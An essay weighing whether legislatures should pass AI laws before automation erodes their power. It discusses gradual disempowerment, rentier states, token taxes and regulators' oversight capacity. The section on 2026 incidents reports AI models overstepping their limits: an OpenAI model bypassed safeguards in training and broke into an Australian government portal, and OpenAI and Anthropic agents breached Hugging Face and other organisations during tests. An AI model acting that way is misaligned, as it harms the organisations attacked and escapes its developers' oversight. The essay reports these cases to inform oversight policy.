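# Whether to pass AI laws before automation weakens the institutions that make them

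## The argument for acting early and the terms of the dispute

One question in technology policy is whether legislatures should pass binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) developers soon or wait until they know more about what the technology does. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *When to Regulate AI* that the real question about any emerging technology is "not whether to regulate, but when". Below, an *early law* is one that a legislature passes before anyone has shown that the harm it addresses occurs, and a *late law* is one that it passes afterward.

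Laws passed early may aim at the wrong thing. Some writers now argue that waiting to pass AI laws carries a less familiar risk, that legislatures may lose the power to bind AI developers, or the motive to protect citizens, as AI systems take over work that people do today, including the work of government. The end state is *institutional obsolescence*, in which a legislature or agency still exists, but it can no longer bind AI developers or check automated systems, or citizens can no longer influence it.

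On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He also wanted the government to have authority to block training and releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and small firms cannot. Congress had passed nothing by the start of December, according to an Axios column reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

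### Four premises and a conclusion

A compact version of the argument for haste comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They expect that a government which draws most of its revenue from AI, and little from workers, will lose its reason to look after workers. Legislatures should therefore pass a tax on AI use "before governments lose all incentives to do so". Stretched to cover AI law in general, the argument needs four premises:

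1. Legislatures can bind AI developers now.
2. Automation will reduce that ability, or the will to use it.
3. The loss will be hard to reverse.
4. A law that passes now would be good enough, and would still hold later.

If all four premises are true, legislatures should act now, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false. For instance, if governments could easily recover lost power, they could wait until they noticed the decline and then rebuild. Opponents dispute different premises, and some accept most of them.

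Some people who want legislatures to bind AI developers doubt that they can do so now. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* quotes two US senators, Ruben Gallego and Chris Van Hollen, lamenting that Congress cannot keep up with AI. The article argues that chips and chatbots are products that people design and that lawmakers can regulate like any others. Getting enough votes is a harder obstacle. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to defeat a filibuster. But the president opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so an override would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

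The executive branch has shown that the state can still stop a developer. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The premise is therefore better supported for the American state as a whole than for Congress acting against a hostile president.

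One objection is that automation may strengthen government rather than weaken it. ARI's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* suggests that advanced AI could "radically improve state capacity", with better services and more responsive bureaucracies. But ARI says this depends on good public policy beforehand, so its argument is doubtful support for waiting.

Fewer objections concern whether the loss would be hard to reverse. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments have more than "one shot" at regulating AI, because people can change the rules that people made. They also regard inaction as a decision with consequences, so they are not defending delay. But their optimism about second chances assumes that a body able to revise the rules will still exist, which proponents of the obsolescence argument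 deny.

Most opponents dispute that a law passed now would be good enough. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in an interview with Wiblin, worries that early law would lock in a concern with rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. He also worries that it might regulate models by the computing power behind them when it should regulate companies, and give enforcement to bodies that AI interests control. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, compares preparing for the wrong threat to the fall of Singapore, where British guns were set up for a naval attack from the south and the Japanese army came from the north. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, goes further and defends doing less, arguing that statutes for new technologies protect incumbents and that the general tools of the common law already suffice.

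Samuel Hammond's position shows that someone can believe government is in serious trouble and still oppose an early law. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2025), he expects that a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability would bring state collapse or regime change even in good scenarios, and that Congress will need to legislate at a rate it has not managed since Franklin Roosevelt was president. He still opposes comprehensive AI statutes at this stage. *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* responds that many rules will indeed go out of date, but so will many decisions to leave an area alone.

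### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Writers who fear that government will become obsolete have different outcomes in mind, and evidence for one outcome is not evidence for the others.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a government may stop responding to its citizens if AI reduces its need for them. States now rely on people for tax revenue, the security forces and the running of the legal system. A state that gets these from AI systems can do more than before, but it has less reason to respond to its citizens because it depends on them less.

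A government may instead still want to check AI systems but lose the ability to do so. It would then lack *oversight capacity*, meaning the information, staff, tools, legal powers and speed it needs to examine AI systems and act on what it finds. CFG's *The Closing Window for AI Governance* calls for technical experts throughout government, faster policy processes and better forecasting if democratic oversight is to survive.

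Alternatively, officials may want to act and understand the systems well enough, but the developers may have too much money or be too central to the economy for anyone to impose much on them. Steven Callander describes the period before this point as a race between lawmakers, who are learning, and an industry that is gaining political influence. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) describes a more radical version, in which the power of autonomous AI does not come from the state at all and in some cases involves the state only as a customer.

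These conditions can occur separately. Ball points out in the magazine Persuasion that tracking an ordinary family has not been worth the cost of a human analyst's time, and that millions of AI agents would bring that cost close to zero without any change in the law. A government with such agents might control AI companies tightly and examine their products expertly while its citizens lost control of the government. The opposite could also happen if voters could remove a parliament at will and its members were eager to regulate, but its agencies could not tell whether a developer was complying.

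A stalled bill also does not prove obsolescence of any kind. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, and he counts AI among the causes of the 2026 election result. A veto that blocks a bill now is a long-standing constitutional power, and the next election may remove the obstacle. The distinction between kinds of obsolescence also matters for remedies, because agencies that automate their inspections may regain oversight capacity while reducing the state's need for human officials.

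### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The worry about timing is much older than modern AI. David Collingridge gave it its standard form, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) reconstructs the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that they exist or are coming, and being able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but the knowledge is missing. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

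Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Chesterman mentions a British Royal Commission of 1906 that studied the risks of motor cars and thought the main one was dust. The harms are obvious today, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

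Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and early on no one can tell how much to spend. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. He also argues that ignorance comes in degrees, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could about the car in 1908. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these two cases it now more closely resembles, so the dilemma alone cannot settle the matter. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) use the dilemma to argue for early law that adapts as evidence comes in. Ball relies on the same dilemma when he complains that nobody yet knows what form the technology will take,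 but it leads him to caution.

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, discuss it alongside Collingridge's dilemma, and the two are easy to confuse. A legislature that could pass a bill in an afternoon would have solved the pacing problem but would still face the dilemma, because it would not know what to put in the bill.

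*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that exponential growth makes it harder for law to keep pace with technology, because people resist the implications of such growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency forecast that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. An article in Lawfare says that governments under such pressure tend either to make rules too early or to study the problem endlessly. It considers premature rules more damaging, which makes sense only if a government that keeps studying will still be able to act when it has finished.

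### What obsolescence adds to the dilemma

In Collingridge's account, the technology becomes hard to change, but the government that would change it stays as strong as it was. Late control is therefore difficult, but a determined government can still impose it. In the obsolescence argument, the government weakens as control becomes harder, so waiting may leave it unable to correct problems at all.

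Collingridge's remedy of correctable rules also becomes less reliable, because someone has to correct them. A legislature that passes a rough law now and plans to fix it in five years is relying on its successors to be able and willing to do so.

But the same reasoning is also a problem for advocates of early laws, and they do not always address it. An agency that can no longer check AI systems cannot enforce existing laws either, so the more government is expected to weaken, the less reason there is to expect an early law to hold. Advocates need to explain why an existing law would outlast the power to make a new one. One possible explanation is that repeal also takes votes, so gridlock protects existing laws. Another is that a law can counter the decline itself, by keeping regulators informed and funded or by limiting what companies may build. Acting early gains little unless at least one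 of these explanations holds. If one does, the choice between acting and waiting depends on which mistake would do more harm.

### The kinds of law at issue

The term "AI law" covers measures with very different timing. Carvão and colleagues distinguish between policies that restrict an activity and policies that enable one, and the proposals in this dispute include both.

*Disclosure duties* require developers to publish information about their models and safety practices, or to report it privately to an agency. These duties restrict developers little. Winter and Bullock estimate that one reporting rule proposed in the United States would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They want such duties now because the information would help drafters improve any stricter rule that follows. There is little benefit in waiting, but a careless duty to publish could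 expose trade secrets, so Winter and Bullock would have developers send sensitive material to a government office.

In an *audit*, outside examiners check whether a developer's safety policies are adequate and whether the developer follows them. Winter and Bullock place audits after disclosure because auditors need something to check claims against.

The dispute over timing is sharpest for *licensing or bans*, under which a developer needs permission to train or release a system, or may not do so at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in its *Summary* (2026) that the only course without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is for humanity to build an "off switch", the means to monitor and halt AI development, and then probably use it. Winter and Bullock think such strict rules are premature and warn that regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect. An error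 in a licensing law could do great damage, but if MIRI is right about the danger, delay could also do great damage, which no later law would repair.

Taxes and income sharing deal with who gains from automation. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on final consumers' use of tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure and bill use. A 10% surcharge would add ten cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. Such a tax depends on oversight capacity because someone has to check whether providers report their token counts accurately. The New York politician Alex Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, proposes an "AI Dividend" to return some of the gains from automation to the public.

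Irwin and colleagues compare the future state to a *rentier state*, one that lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work. They also leave open the difficulty that a token tax is itself income of this kind. Passing it early would protect the treasury, but it would not by itself give the government a reason to spend the money on citizens. A dividend that citizens can claim by right comes closer to providing that reason, as long as a later legislature leaves it alone.

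*Funding for public agencies* restricts no one directly. It pays for staff, testing and secure handling of information, and Winter and Bullock argue that it must come early because this capacity takes years to build. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure. According to Bullock (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Libertarians object that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them, and Bullock admits that he cannot promise that it won't.

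## How replacing human labour could weaken citizens' hold on government

The case for early AI law rests on the assumption that automation will reduce a government's ability or willingness to act. The claim about willingness depends on a theory that governments look after citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices, all of which people can refuse to do.

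### Why states need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that people keep a state working for them deliberately, by voting or petitioning, and also without meaning to, because a state that runs on human labour has to keep the people who supply it educated, healthy and more or less willing. The paper follows the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they depended on their populations for work, taxes and military service. For example, a state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a mass army has a reason to extend political rights to its recruits.

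Even a totalitarian state depends on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Ordinary government also relies on most people paying their taxes and obeying the law without being forced.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reduce the motives for treating citizens well to two. Citizens bring in money, through taxes for states and profits for companies, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government with neither motive might still treat people well, but only because it wanted to.

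Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies a similar theory to the history of democracy. He borrows it from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who ask when elites will stop resisting majority rule. Before industrialisation, elites mostly held their wealth in land, which a majority could vote to divide up. Industrialisation gave them less to fear from democracy, because factories are harder to divide and their owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also gain from the public schools that voters demand. Crowded cities and mass armies, in turn, made it more dangerous for elites to refuse reform.

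Garfinkel thinks automation could undo both changes. Strikes would lose their force, and governments might use machines to put down protests. If most people lived on welfare payments, they might demand more redistribution, while the rich would no longer benefit from an educated workforce. He notes that states have existed for about five thousand years but democracy has been common for only about two hundred, and if he had to bet, he would expect democracy to decline. He concedes that the theory leaves many historical cases unexplained and ignores culture, so his forecast is a guess, though the mechanism he proposes is plausible.

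### How automation would remove the need

Taxation is the simplest case. If AI systems do most of the work, they generate most of the taxable income, and a worker's schooling or health makes little difference to the state's budget.

A government also depends on its soldiers, and it risks a coup or a mutiny if it mistreats them or their families. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would reduce that risk, because the weapons have no families. *Gradual Disempowerment* also expects AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it early, which would make revolt less effective as a last resort.

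Officials and judges apply the law with discretion, and they can question what their superiors want. Software that replaces them has only the discretion that someone gives it. (Automating the bureaucracy also affects whether anyone can oversee it, which is a separate problem.)

This can happen without anyone planning it. A state may automate its army because its rivals are doing so, and its offices because software costs less than clerks. Leaders may also like software because, if they can control it, it doesn't take bribes or build a rival power base. Each decision can be sensible by itself, but together they reduce the number of people whose cooperation the state needs.

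On this argument, even politicians no worse than today's could come to neglect the public, because they would lose less by doing so. Drago and Laine give the example of teachers, whose jobs people often call safe from automation because parents will always want a human in the classroom. They argue that this demand may survive while the state loses its incentive to fund schools, since it would no longer earn a return on educated workers.

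Elections could continue as AI replaced human labour. Legislators might ask AI systems which bills to pass, how to draft them and how to interpret existing law, and other AI systems might carry out the resulting laws. Voters would still choose between candidates, but their choice would affect less of what the government did. If a government then restricted the right to vote or ignored an election result, the public would have fewer ways to punish it.

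This last step is weaker than the ones before it. Pensioners rarely serve in the army and can't strike, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. The reply is that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, in states where ignoring an election would bring the economy to a halt. Nobody has seen how well votes protect people when the state needs almost nobody's labour.

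The record of democracies is more reassuring than Garfinkel's account. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds, using evidence from 1920 to 2019, that high economic development sustains multiparty politics. It also finds that would-be autocrats have struggled to stop competition between parties once it is under way, and that democracies that backslid have more often survived than broken down. AI should help democracy by making countries richer if wealth itself is protective, but the record cannot separate the effect of being rich from the effect of needing workers, because every rich democracy in that century also relied on human labour.

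Drago and Laine accept part of this objection. They think states came to care more for their people because of Enlightenment ideas and affluence as well as incentives, and they expect AI to make generosity more affordable. How far one shares their fear depends largely on how much of that change one attributes to incentives. A rich automated state could support its whole population for a small part of its income, and it might do so out of habit or conviction for a long time.

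### Inequality and redistribution

Bell and Korinek's *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) makes a version of the argument that requires much less automation. It describes a feedback loop in which AI increases inequality, inequality undermines democracy, and a weakened democracy adopts policies that increase inequality further. A later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), attributes the political damage from inequality to the influence of elites and the discontent of everyone else. This could happen even if workers remained useful, as long as they lost bargaining power relative to the owners of capital.

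The loop can also run the other way. Bell and Korinek think policies that protect democracy would reduce inequality, which would then strengthen democracy. In the short term, they want governments to steer AI towards working with people, strengthen workers' bargaining power and stop the tax code from rewarding automation. Later measures would distribute the surplus from AI and deal with market concentration. They urge policymakers to act quickly. Such a loop makes early action more valuable, but it also implies that a late reform could start a recovery if democracy still worked well enough to pass one.

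In an interview with Fortune (2026), Acemoglu called for less inequality and slower job destruction to avoid deeper institutional decline. He said President Trump's authoritarian tendencies were weakening American institutions but were not the root cause of the country's structural problems. If institutions are already declining for older reasons, researchers will struggle to measure how much AI contributes.

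If people lose their wages to automation, the state could pay them instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this may weaken citizens politically even if it solves the economic problem. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. Citizens who relied on government payments instead of wages would lose that leverage, and the state would gain leverage over them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to meet this objection by distributing power as well as money. They suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing capacity. Only that citizen could activate the capacity or lease it to others, so people could withhold it much as workers withhold labour.

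One weakness of the idea is that the chips would sit in data centres within some government's reach, so a key would give leverage only while the operators of those data centres honoured it. Overriding millions of keys might be harder for a government than stopping a payment, especially if the chips would not run without the keys. But if officials could reassign the capacity, a key would offer no more protection than a payment.

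### What labour taxes can raise

Economists can put numbers on one part of the argument, the shrinking tax base. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

Here *a* is capital's share of national income, so 1 − *a* is labour's share. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly the labour tax base responds to taxation. If *e* is 0.5, a 10% fall in what workers keep of each dollar they earn shrinks the base by roughly 5%. The top of the fraction is everything labour earns, and dividing by the bottom reduces that amount because people work less, or declare less, as the tax rate rises.

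Labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, so capital's share, *a*, is now roughly 0.4. With *e* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46% of GDP. If *a* rises to 0.9, it gives 0.1 / 1.05, or about 9.5%. The table adds a case in between. It also shows the tax rate on labour income that each maximum implies and the revenue from a more ordinary rate of 30%, assuming labour's share stays as given.

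| Capital's share (*a*) | Labour's share | Most that labour taxes can raise | Tax rate this implies | Revenue at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% of GDP | 46% of GDP | 77% | 18% of GDP |
| 0.7 | 30% of GDP | 26% of GDP | 87% | 9% of GDP |
| 0.9 | 10% of GDP | 9.5% of GDP | 95% | 3% of GDP |

The maximum is a theoretical ceiling, and taking 77% of all wages would cause other problems. The elasticity also matters less as labour's share falls. At *a* = 0.9, the ceiling would be only 10% even if people did not respond to taxes at all, because there would be so little labour income to tax.

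A smaller labour tax base doesn't prove that citizens have lost their leverage, because the state can still tax the income that has moved to capital, either directly or when people spend it. Korinek and Lockwood separate two stages of an AI-driven economy. In the earlier stage, labour's share falls but humans still do most of the consuming, so taxes on consumption can replace taxes on wages. The state has to decide how much AI capital to "harvest" only in the later stage, when AI systems both produce and consume. Irwin and colleagues confine their proposal to the earlier stage because the later one arises only in the most extreme forecasts.

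Still, a full treasury doesn't guarantee that the public has influence. If most people owned shares in AI companies through their pension funds, they would pay little tax on wages, but the state would still get revenue from their property. If a handful of companies paid nearly all the tax, the state would be just as solvent, but those companies would have the leverage. If people lived on public payments and paid tax when they spent them, the treasury would only be taking back some of its own money. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures revenue from labour and not what would happen to the state if its citizens stopped cooperating.

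### A tax on AI use

Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to pass their tax on tokens before governments lose the incentive to protect workers. They address their paper mainly to machine-learning researchers, and ask them to work out how such a tax would function. They argue that existing tax systems give companies a reason to replace staff with AI. Governments usually tax labour more heavily than capital to encourage investment, and they treat AI models as capital even when the models do work that people used to do. As companies replace staff, governments lose tax revenue from wages and may have to spend more on the unemployed. They may find it hard to recover the money from AI companies, since multinational firms can move intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

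Irwin and colleagues do not assume that mass unemployment is inevitable, and they say the question is still open. They cite Engel's Pause as a historical warning. From about 1790 to 1830, real wages in Britain stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. New work eventually arrived, but living standards suffered for decades first. The comparison supports their concern about living standards better than their concern about political leverage, because British mill owners still needed workers throughout the period, even though they paid them badly.

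To enforce the tax, cloud companies, which run the models on their own machines, would check providers' token counts for the government. They would first compare the reported tokens with usage data collected from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use. The last resort would be an audit of the system's internals. Rates would vary by model family, because each family splits the same text into a different number of tokens. Each country would tax the AI use within its borders, so countries with no AI industry would also receive revenue.

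Parts of the enforcement plan are weak. A cloud company can act as an independent check on a developer only if they are separate firms. When one firm does both, Irwin and colleagues merely apply the same duties to it. They also list models that users run on their own hardware as an unsolved problem.

A larger problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumption. Irwin and colleagues exempt business use, such as a chatbot that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. A company that replaced its accountants with AI agents would therefore pay no token tax, even though taxes on automation are meant to stop the tax system from favouring this kind of substitution. The tax might raise some money from households but leave most of the incentive to automate in place. Hendrycks and colleagues float a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates, but leave its structure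 for later.

A government that had stopped caring about its citizens would still want money, and oil states have not needed public-spirited rulers to take a large share of oil income. If governments are going to lose their incentive to serve citizens, that is a reason to settle early how the money will be spent, but not a reason to hurry the tax. The tax is urgent only if AI companies are likely to become strong enough to block it.

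### Evidence from oil states

Irwin and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, rely on the comparison with rentier states. Rentier state theory predicts that rulers who live on oil revenue will neglect their people, but oil states differ too much for this to hold in general. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", but Drago and Laine quote research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that contradicts this for Oman.

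Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. Most people there remain in abject poverty, and a small circle around the president controls the oil money.

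Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers think they must do to stay in power. If some oil rulers are generous because they fear being overthrown, a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear and might behave more like Equatorial Guinea's.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022 the average OECD country drew 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes, while Norway gets about 30% from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. In their view, the curse will have taken hold when national budgets look more like those of these resource states. But Norway is a prosperous democracy that depends on resources about as much as Congo does, so the measure would flag both countries without distinguishing between them.

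Political scientists have also tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, and they disagree. Early studies mostly compared countries with one another. The Gulf monarchies have more oil and less democracy than most of Europe, but they might have been monarchies even without the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead used records from 1800 to 2006 to test whether individual countries became more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

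Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the relationship had changed during those two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and the money began to reach rulers. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing for a change at that point, and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy in the later period.

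Their reply fits the theory well, since oil can free a ruler from depending on the public only if the ruler receives the money. It also limits what the comparison can prove about AI, because Andersen and Ross's result concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic, whereas writers on AI mostly fear that established democracies will decay. Norway was holding elections long before it found oil. And if AI profits stay with private companies, or flow abroad to the countries where those companies are based, most governments will be weak towards companies, as the oil producers of the 1950s were, rather than independent of citizens.

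Drago and Laine think the comparison with oil understates the danger, because oil has never replaced soldiers or clerks. They also note that oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate people for other industries. Their arguments are reasonable but concern differences between AI and oil, so evidence from oil states can't confirm them. That evidence supports the more modest claim that income independent of citizens can help an autocracy last.

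### Jobs and the speed of adoption

So far there is little sign that economies need people less. The clearest effects are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Irwin and colleagues describe this result slightly wrongly, as a 16% rise in unemployment in exposed early-career roles with no change for experienced workers. The study measured employment, which can fall in one occupation without unemployment rising if people find different work.

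Drago and Laine predicted roughly this order in 2025. They expected large firms to stop hiring junior staff before dismissing anyone, and then to automate upwards through the ranks. The early data fit the start of that sequence but can't confirm the rest. Young people in a few occupations are also a small part of the workforce, and a state that needs somewhat fewer junior programmers still depends on nearly all its other workers.

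Wages may be a poor warning sign that AI will replace most workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. Good wages would fit both that path and a future in which AI never replaces most workers. Forecasts of which jobs will go are little help either. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, finds that current models differ widely on which occupations and sectors are vulnerable.

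The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will replace human labour slowly even if the technology improves quickly. Turning a new method into a useful product takes time, as does learning to use it and reorganising work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Safety requirements slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They expect many people to move into jobs directing and checking AI systems.

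The figure for work hours is two years old, and AI systems can now do far more without supervision. That doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about how fast organisations change. Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, but argue that firms that hold back will lose out to competitors. This argument is more convincing for software companies than for hospitals, and least convincing for government departments, which have no domestic competitors.

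If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, legislatures have more time, and the case for passing a law this year on these grounds is weaker. But when change is slow, there is no obvious moment to act. A legislature waiting for evidence that citizens had lost leverage would have to decide beforehand what to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from capital and labour, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

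Those measures cover the economy, but the state's other needs may change at a different speed. A government could automate surveillance and much of its policing while businesses still depended on human workers. People would then keep the power to strike but lose much of their power to protest, and employment figures would look normal.

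## How governments could lose the ability to oversee automated systems

Even a government that still depended on its citizens could lose the ability to oversee automated systems. Oversight requires information, staff, measurement, speed and legal power. Any of these can fail, and having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Excellent engineers can't judge a model they have never seen, and an agency that knows a model is dangerous but has no power over its release can only warn others.

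Regulators may lose the ability to oversee automated systems by falling behind the companies they regulate, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns this risk. Agencies may also hand their own work to AI until officials can no longer explain the decisions they sign. This second risk is still mostly a forecast, though some governments have begun to draft rules with AI.

### What developers must tell governments

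IFP, a Washington think tank, says that AI companies know far more about their models than officials do. Companies keep much of their knowledge secret from competitors, and the rest circulates among specialists rather than in federal agencies. The few briefings officials get tend to be general and sanitised. No one has the staff to investigate some basic questions, such as whether AI systems already installed on the government's secure networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

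Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has better access than most agencies. But its researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Winter and Bullock show that disclosure duties vary in how much they require. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers write a safety framework explaining how they reduce risks, and a report on how each model complies with it. Some of these documents go to a regulator, the European AI Office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require much less. Developers must publish a safety protocol, but the leading companies were already producing similar documents voluntarily.

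The US federal government has no equivalent. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required companies to report the results of their internal safety tests and the measures they took to prevent theft of their models. Developers asked for changes to the details but didn't object to the idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

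Employees could fill some of the gap, but the law protects them only in some cases. California protects workers who report violations of the law. The state's SB 53 also protects staff who warn about catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. Yet a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, so an engineer outside the safety team who alerted the government might have had no protection. In the EU, staff who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection since August 2026, but those who report a danger that breaks no EU law generally do not.

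### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the Medicare portal, an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the model had bypassed safeguards during training.

The Australian government heard about the break-in twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find out, then between ten days and six weeks to report it. A law requiring prompt reports could have shortened only the second delay. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to monitor its models more closely, or someone outside the company to watch the training.

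The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, became public much sooner, but the victim announced it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the incident report OpenAI published in August, it concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack only on 20 July, four days after the public learned of it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April.

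Companies were the first to report all these incidents, so the record contains only what a company noticed and disclosed. Nobody knows how many similar events developers missed. Trends are also hard to interpret, because better monitoring could raise the number of known incidents even as the actual number fell.

Existing reporting duties might not have helped. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's emergency services office. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured, and a break-in at a statistics website would rarely injure anyone. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill in Congress to require reports of more kinds of safety incident.

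### Money and staff

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the year and allocated $10 million of it, about half of one per cent, to CAISI.

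Winter and Bullock put the funding of Britain's AISI at roughly ten times CAISI's, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* at almost six. The last two figures are compatible, because Transformer's includes a $10 million loan to CAISI from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The loan brings CAISI's total to about $15 million a year, while AISI has the equivalent of $80 million to $90 million.

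IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, and $26 million to do a minimal version of that work. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but made the request before Anthropic released Mythos. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would receive $850 million.

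The American government has neglected AI oversight, but these figures are poor evidence that it has lost the ability to do it. It could still buy the missing capacity for $84 million, which IFP points out is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

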